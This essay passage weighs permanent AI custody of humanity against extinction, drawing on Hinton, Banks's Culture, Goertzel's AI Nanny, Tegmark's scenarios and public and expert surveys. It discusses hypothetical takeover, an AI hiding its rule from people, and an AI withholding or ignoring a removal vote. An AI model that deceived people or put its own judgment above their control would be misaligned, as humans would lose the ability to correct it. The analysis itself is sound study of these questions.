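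### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, wants developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate them. He made this case in a talk reported by Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton said that any smart AI would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts a maternal AI with an obedient assistant.

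However, a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. Babies also grow up, and a mother who kept her son helpless for forty years so she could go on looking after him would be doing him a terrible wrong, however much she loved him.

Hinton does not think today's AIs have this instinct. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that at present "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal they are given. In 2025 he expected most AIs that cared about people to keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was asking whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their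 own code.

His earlier argument is a good one for deliberate changes. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop loving them. But an AI could damage its concern for people by accident while rewriting itself. If only "most" caring AIs kept the instinct, a great deal would depend on whether the one in charge had kept it.

### The Culture and its Minds

The best-known fictional society of this kind is the Culture, from the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. Its citizens use no money, can have almost anything they ask for and live in perfect health for about four hundred years. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless". It deals with this by trying to improve less advanced civilisations.

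In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that the main problem with the Culture is that the Minds exist, even if they never meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who raises the armies and defeats the witch while the four children contribute little. Charity work can't give the citizens' lives a purpose, because a Mind would do it better and faster. Yudkowsky asks whether people would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around to replace them as the main characters. He would like humans to grow gradually into Minds themselves and then decide what sort of galaxy to create.

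A reader of the essay replies that humans need the Minds, because ambitious people would otherwise seize power and wreck any peaceful society. Another points out that if people could become Minds, somebody would want to do it immediately, and everyone else would then live beside a superior being. Slowing that person down to protect other people's pride would be hard to justify. So part of what bothers Yudkowsky about the Culture could also happen in a human-directed future.

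His question also tests only whether people would give up the Minds if they lost nothing by doing so. Someone could say yes and still refuse to give up ten of their four hundred years to do it. In that case, the Culture's retained fraction is only slightly below 1.

### A nanny for two hundred years

People might accept stewardship more readily if it had an end date. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AI that would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened its mission. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing things that a large majority of people would oppose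 if they knew about them in advance.

Goertzel admits that the idea is odious and that he hates being bossed around. He defends it as an unpleasant necessity, much as people defend government. He expects technology to make it increasingly easy for small groups to do enormous damage, and thinks people will need time to work out what kind of superintelligence they want.

But the nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. If that AI didn't answer to people either, they would have exchanged one custodian for another. Goertzel also suggests that if people still had no good plan after 200 years, they could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a version that would prevent any greater superintelligence forever, much like Tegmark's "Gatekeeper".

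Governments might agree to install the nanny, or one group might install it without asking anybody else. If people then discovered a fatal flaw in the plan, they could not undo it. Goertzel's only reply is "Oops." *Nanny AI* also summarises an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a permanently friendly superintelligence. If so, the nanny would be little or no easier to build safely than the AI it is supposed to give people time to design.

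### A ruler that hides

In Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, as Conn summarises it, the AI makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in the "Benevolent Dictator" and "Zookeeper" scenarios know that an AI is in charge.

Most people would presumably rather live under the hidden god than in the zoo, so honesty isn't the most important thing about a custodian. But deception could still do harm. If a scientist spends thirty years on a cure and the AI slipped the crucial idea into her data, she hasn't achieved what she thinks she has, though the achievement would be hers if the AI had only kept wars from interrupting her. Secrecy also makes the AI's mistakes harder to correct, because people can't complain to a ruler they don't know they have.

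The hidden god gives people a feeling of control, but Growiec holds that continued human control is part of what humanity wants. If he is right, an AI that gave people everything they wanted would have to hand back power, and its custody would soon end.

How much it matters whether the AI cares about people depends on whether they want control for its own sake. A diabetic woman might insist on giving herself insulin because a nurse once got the dose wrong, and happily stop once she had a reliable pump. But she might refuse to let a matchmaker choose her husband even if its couples were happier than average. If people want to direct humanity's future only to make sure it goes well, a trustworthy AI could satisfy them without giving up power, but it couldn't if they want to direct it the way she wants to choose her husband. Yudkowsky would leave the AI to work out which is true, so under his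 plan, people might never get control if the AI concluded that their wiser selves wouldn't want it.

### Left alone or moulded

An AI that cares more about people won't necessarily leave them freer to develop in their own direction. People on the reserve have lost the chance to settle other stars, but their languages, religions and arguments are still their own. Another AI might mould humanity to its taste by manipulating adults, educating children or deciding which children are born. An AI that hardly thinks about people is unlikely to bother with any of this, whereas a devoted one might do it constantly. If the devoted AI had a distorted idea of what is good for people, they could be better off with less of its attention.

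The AI could mould people gently. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, the Culture's people speak a language that superior minds designed for them, and one of its machines has been told that people who stop using the language for long begin to think and act differently. A single custodian could push everyone the same way for a million years. Parents, teachers and advertisers also shape people, but they pull in different directions, and children can rebel against them.

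A steward could limit how much it intervenes in people's lives. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that a good future might have a few background rules that everyone could learn and that would work like laws of nature. The AI should not try to perfect the details of anybody's life. For example, it could end ageing, which he regards as one of the present rules, and let people decide what to do with the extra centuries. This would give them most of the benefits of care while letting their culture remain their own.

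### An AI that cares a little

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes an AI that cares slightly about people, a case between devotion and indifference. He suggests that its goodwill might come from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly worked.

Some skeptics doubt that an AI that cares about people would keep them in lasting custody. It would have to care enough to spare humanity, but not enough to give people the long lives and the share of the universe they want. That degree of care seems unlikely to the skeptics, so they expect either extinction or a future close to what people want.

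A simple model helps to show when they are right. Let *x* be the share of the cosmic endowment that the AI leaves to people, and let *w* be the weight it gives to their good, with 1 − *w* going to its own projects. If every star is as useful as the last for both purposes, the AI chooses *x* to maximise

$$wx+(1-w)(1-x)$$

When *w* is below one half, the best choice is to give people nothing, and when *w* is above one half, the best choice is to give them everything. There is no stable middle. But suppose the AI thinks that people benefit less and less from each extra star, so that their good grows with the logarithm of their share. It then maximises

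$$w\ln x+(1-w)(1-x),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{w}{1-w}$$

for any *w* up to one half. An AI that gives people's good a weight of one in a million would leave them about a millionth of the endowment, or 400 trillion stars. A little more care means a little more territory, and nothing pushes the outcome to either extreme.

The logarithmic version seems closer to ordinary goodwill. People who would save a civilisation of octopuses want those octopuses to live well, but don't want to fill the galaxy with them. Similarly, the United States has kept Yellowstone as a park since 1872 without turning the rest of Wyoming over to wildlife. An AI could also understand exactly what people want and still not give it to them, just as many people who love their cats have them neutered.

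So the middle case is probably more likely than the argument implies. It could still end in other ways, for instance if the AI's values drifted or a rival without goodwill defeated the AI.

### Consent and a way out

Suppose that after years of open debate, 95% of people vote to put an AI steward in charge permanently. This is much better than a conquest, because nobody has to die and most people get what they asked for. But the other 5% did not agree, and neither did anyone born later, so even if the vote justifies the start of the AI's rule, it may not justify that rule ten thousand years later.

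The power to end the AI's rule would change the arrangement more than consent does, because people would then be delegating to the AI rather than living in its custody. But humanity as a whole would need this power. People in Banks's novels are free to leave the Culture, and some do. This helps those who hate living there, but it gives those who stay no say over the Minds. In *Excession*, a group of Minds manoeuvres a cruel alien species into a war so that the Culture can reform it, and no human is in a position to stop them.

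A better exit would be a referendum every fifty years that the AI was certain to obey. People would need honest information about how the world was doing and the ability to run it without the AI. Minsky's point about unplugging a computer that a country depends on applies here. A society whose last human surgeon died three centuries ago could have the legal right to dismiss the AI but no practical way to do so. To keep the exit open, people would have to continue training surgeons and engineers and let them do some of the real work, even though the AI would make fewer mistakes.

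An AI that obeyed the vote only when it agreed with the result would not give people a reliable way to end its custody. Yudkowsky's plan has this weakness until people's actual votes replace their predicted wishes. If the AI would obey even when it disagreed with the result, people could regain control, although it would be strong enough to refuse. Sparrow would still say that they were not free, because their power would depend on the AI's willingness to listen. But they would be much like citizens whose army could stage a coup and never does, and most people would call those citizens self-governing.

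### Which losses a steward could repair

On the linear impersonal view, whether the AI cares about people could make an enormous difference. If the steward filled the galaxies with people as well off as those in the managed society, custody's retained fraction would be 0.9, compared with about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for the same society around one star. But an AI devoted to people won't necessarily want more of them. A steward that cared only about the eight billion already alive might see no reason to create anyone else. It could give each of them a superb life and leave nearly every star unused, which a total utilitarian would consider almost as wasteful as rule by an indifferent AI.

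A steward might not improve daily life much for the people alive at the takeover if a misaligned AI would have kept them comfortable anyway. Both arrangements would then score 0.90 on the strict person-affecting view. But a steward would be more reliable, because it would go on looking after people even when this interfered with its other plans. If a misaligned custodian had a one in three chance of neglecting people until their lives were worth 30 points instead of 90, its expected score would fall to 0.70.

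A steward could also undo much of the loss from halted growth. It might let people live for millions of years and expand their minds, and it might correct injustices that an indifferent AI would leave alone. In the earlier example, where enhancement makes a free life ten times as good, lifting the ban on enhancement would raise the retained fraction for people now alive from 0.09 back to about 0.9.

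Even an AI that cared about people would dominate them, because it could still overrule everyone. The domination might fade if people became as capable as the AI, or if the AI gave them a vote that it could not ignore. But if the AI expected people to misuse that power, it could refuse them both for their own good.

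## Do the public and experts think extinction is uniquely bad?

Anyone judging AI custody has to weigh the lives it spares against the future it takes away. Philosophers weigh these very differently, and psychologists have begun to study how the public does. The best-known experiments, in Schubert, Caviola and Faber's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), tested Parfit's guess that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction.

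### Near-extinction and extinction

About 2,500 British and American adults and Oxford students took part. In the main experiments, they compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Parfit's war killed 99%, but Schubert and colleagues chose 80% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst in that order. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everybody dead. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second difference was greater.

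Other groups read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. A fourth added that if humanity survived, it would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

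| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die, not people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that participants feel strongly for the victims, for whom a catastrophe that kills 80% of people is nearly as terrible as one that kills everyone, and tend not to think about the distant future unless prompted. The evidence about sterility is weaker than the rest, because the American increase from 19% to 29% could be due to chance.

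The people in the last column named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. There were only 65 of them in the final comparison, and they presumably chose that cause partly because they already thought extinction was uniquely bad. But the gap between them and the public was much smaller when the future was certain to be wonderful, so some of the disagreement seems to be about what the future will be like. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected better thought extinction was worse.

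The percentages leave out everyone who didn't rank the three outcomes in the expected order, which was 17% of the British group with no extra information and 34% of the equivalent group of students. Some of them may have misread the question. Others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world, and their reasons would have been especially relevant to the worse kinds of custody.

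### What the answers suggest about custody

The survivors of a catastrophe that kills 80% of people could rebuild, like the survivors of Parfit's 99% war, but people in custody never can. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about custody, through how much people mind the deaths compared with the lost future. Someone who mainly minds the deaths should think peaceful custody is far better than extinction, while someone who mainly minds the lost future may think it is hardly better.

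A rough calculation gives an idea of the weights. Suppose that losing humanity's future is as bad as *L* billion deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion deaths and the loss of the future. Extinction is then uniquely bad only if

$$1.6+L>6.4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L>4.8$$

Most participants who received no extra information answered as if *L* were below 4.8. In the earlier example, where a living person scores 100 in the human-directed future and 90 in custody, humanity's continuation would then be worth at most 480 billion points. The retained fraction of peaceful custody would be between 0.90 and 0.94 if custody preserved all the value of continuation, and at least 0.56 if it preserved none.

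The participants were not doing this calculation, and they may also have counted the survivors' grief and hardship, which would allow *L* to be higher. Still, their answers give little support to the view that comfortable custody is nearly as bad as extinction.

The answers about the very good future are harder to interpret. Its description includes an end to war, crime and depression, and much greater happiness, but not who would be in charge. A managed society could fit that description almost exactly. A participant who thought losing that future was a tragedy might have valued its happiness, which an AI could provide, or might have assumed that people would still govern themselves.

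The same design could test views of custody directly. The best outcome would be a wonderful future that people direct themselves, the middle one would be a comfortable life under an AI that nobody could ever remove, and the worst would be extinction. Asking participants whether the difference between the best and middle outcomes is greater than the difference between the middle and worst would show whether they put *r* above or below one half.

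### Surveys that mention both outcomes

No published study seems to have asked people to compare extinction with permanent disempowerment in this way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) comes closest. In October 2023, 118 AI researchers and 396 American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from AI, including extinction and a "dystopia" in which AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of government that most people find unacceptable.

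Both groups thought existential risks, including these two, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would have a greater impact. People who rated the impact of the AI takeover as high also tended to rate the impact of extinction as high, with a correlation of 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters. This doesn't mean they thought the two were equally bad, since correlated ratings can still be much higher for one than for the other.

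The survey also has a problem with its scale, which ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A person who thought extinction was a million times worse than dystopia could rate both near the top and had no way to express the difference. The survey's examples of dystopia included constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion, so voters were not asked about a comfortable managed society.

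Pollsters ask people how likely these outcomes are instead of how bad they would be. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% considered loss of control likely but not destruction. Some of them may have been imagining something like custody, but they could also have meant a chaotic world that nobody controls.

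An earlier American survey points the other way. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent if those respondents expected someone to use an obedient AI to kill everyone, but people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

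### Sixth out of eight

Even people who think extinction is terrible may not want governments to make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese people conducted between 2022 and 2024. In each of three samples, about two-thirds said that extinction in the next century would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Custody needn't involve that pain and could fulfil at least part of the duty, but it would either end human progress or let the AI decide whether it continued.

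When Americans ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, was 2.7 places for extinction. Random ranking would have produced 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

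The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In a different American sample, who were not shown any competing issues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general." The median person in that sample put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for reducing the risk to deserve top priority.

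A low ranking is weak evidence about how bad people think extinction would be. Someone could think extinction is the worst thing imaginable and still rank healthcare first, because hospitals help people today and nobody is sure how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest comparing extinction with other catastrophes in future work.

### Two outcomes in one question

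Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so their probabilities cover both outcomes together.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
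|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents to the 2022 survey had given almost the same answers to the two versions it included. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since AI has advanced much faster than the respondents expected. They are also not quite coherent, because the median probability for disasters caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for all disasters caused by AI, and a subset can't be more likely than the whole group.

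The survey question combines extinction with other outcomes, so its results are hard to use for comparing custody with extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers wanted to include any scenario that effectively ended humanity, even if some people were still alive. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but suggests that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other dangers.

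The word "similarly" also makes the answers hard to interpret, because two researchers with the same forecasts can answer differently. Suppose both expect a 3% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a comfortable managed society. One thinks permanent loss of control is about as severe as extinction, so answers 23%. The other thinks comfortable custody is not severe at all, so answers 3%.

People who report these numbers often drop the second half of the question, which is about disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk", although it warns elsewhere that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts disempowerment in brackets. Even Grace and colleagues present the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

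Newer surveys haven't separated the two outcomes either. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* listed the results as still to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that adapted the combined question for an audience at Harvard. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, though people who attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. They could have feared extinction, custody or something else.

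### Forecasts that keep the outcomes apart

Nesov separates extinction from permanent disempowerment in a reply below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He gave perhaps a 2% chance that people would capture a significant part of the cosmic endowment and 20% that they would go extinct. He added perhaps 1% for s-risks, which he defined very broadly as any distortion of humanity's future that people would object to on reflection, apart from the lack of resources. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment in which people live reasonably well on a small allotment.

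These are one person's rough guesses, but they show how much the label matters. Nesov's chance of doom is about 20% if doom means extinction and 98% if it means losing most of the cosmic endowment. Leaving aside the 1% for s-risks, the expected value of the future on the retained-fraction scale is

$$0.02\times1+0.77\,r$$

This comes to 0.71 with an *r* of 0.90, but only 0.02 with an *r* close to zero, and nearly all of that 0.02 comes from the small chance that people get a large share of the universe. For someone with Nesov's probabilities, deciding what custody is worth would change the total far more than halving the risk of extinction would.

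His figures imply that extinction occurs in about a fifth of the futures in which people fail to get a large share. Greenblatt similarly estimates a 25% chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill everyone. Their agreement is weak evidence because both figures are informal guesses by people in the same online community.

### What the warnings are about

Public statements about AI differ in the same way. The best known is a one-sentence statement from 2023, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes in full. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not cover a managed society in which everybody lives to 150.

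Human survival under AI custody would be an example of what the Statement on Superintelligence warns about. The statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Its concerns include disempowerment and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", with extinction listed last. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Even the kindest AI custodian would fail that standard. A human dictator with an obedient AI might meet it, because Burnham's demand doesn't cover how many humans share control.

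The change in wording doesn't show that people have become more worried about custody. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2025 statement. A sentence meant to attract hundreds of signatures has to name something nearly everybody opposes, and extinction is the obvious choice. Both someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is just as bad and someone who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler could sign a sentence about extinction.

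News coverage can blur the difference further. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a warning about death. The same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Irreversible loss of control could end in extinction or in custody, but the headline mentions only extinction.

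The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" as possible results of losing control of AI, but adds that the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic. It doesn't suggest how much worse extinction would be than marginalisation.

### How much weight should intuitions carry?

If most people don't find extinction uniquely bad, philosophers who care so much about the distant future may be wrong. *Democratising Risk* objects that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines the danger as a huge loss of value, based on assumptions that most people don't share. In Schubert and colleagues' table, 86% of the specialists found extinction uniquely bad, against about 20% of the public, which supports the claim that the specialists are unusual. The difference doesn't settle who is right, and the public's answers have weaknesses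 of their own.

One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond similarly however many people are at stake. Coleman and colleagues asked one group of Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, and then asked the same about extinction. For someone who counted only deaths, the threshold for extinction should be 8,000 times lower than for the city. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction only from 20% to 9.5%, and it didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. A 10–15 minute lesson in multiplying an event's probability by how much is at stake didn't change that ranking either.

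People who respond so weakly to the difference between a city and the whole world are unlikely to respond accurately to the difference between one star and 400 billion billion. The feeling that nothing could justify risking common-sense utopia may be unreliable for the same reason. These intuitions are therefore poor evidence against the linear view, but people's difficulty imagining large numbers doesn't show that value grows in proportion to them.

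Some intuitions that favor the person-affecting view don't involve large numbers. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if one more happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. The question doesn't require imagining billions of people, so scope insensitivity can't explain why so many were unsure. Narveson and Broome, who have thought about the question at length, also find it intuitive that adding a happy person is neutral. The public's hesitation therefore gives the person-affecting view some support, even if people's rankings of catastrophes don't.

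A second weakness is that people may not have had a settled opinion before the survey. Schubert, in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, suggests that lay views about extinction may be especially unstable because the questions are difficult and most people haven't thought much about them. Probability estimates are unstable too. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked.

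Schubert and colleagues think that people might find extinction uniquely bad more often if they reflected on it. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad, but they may differ in other ways, such as how readily they treat a moral question as a calculation. The reminder about the long term also drew attention to only one side of the question. An equally relevant reminder of what it would be like to watch four in every five people die might have moved the answers in the opposite direction.

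Custody is even less familiar than extinction, but parts of it resemble familiar situations. Many people have depended on a parent, a nurse or an employer who could overrule them, and some have lived under a government they could not remove. Their views on whether such a life is worth living, or is humiliating even when everyone is kind, deserve to be taken seriously. Their views on living that way for a million years deserve less weight, and their views on how much the unused galaxies matter deserve hardly any.
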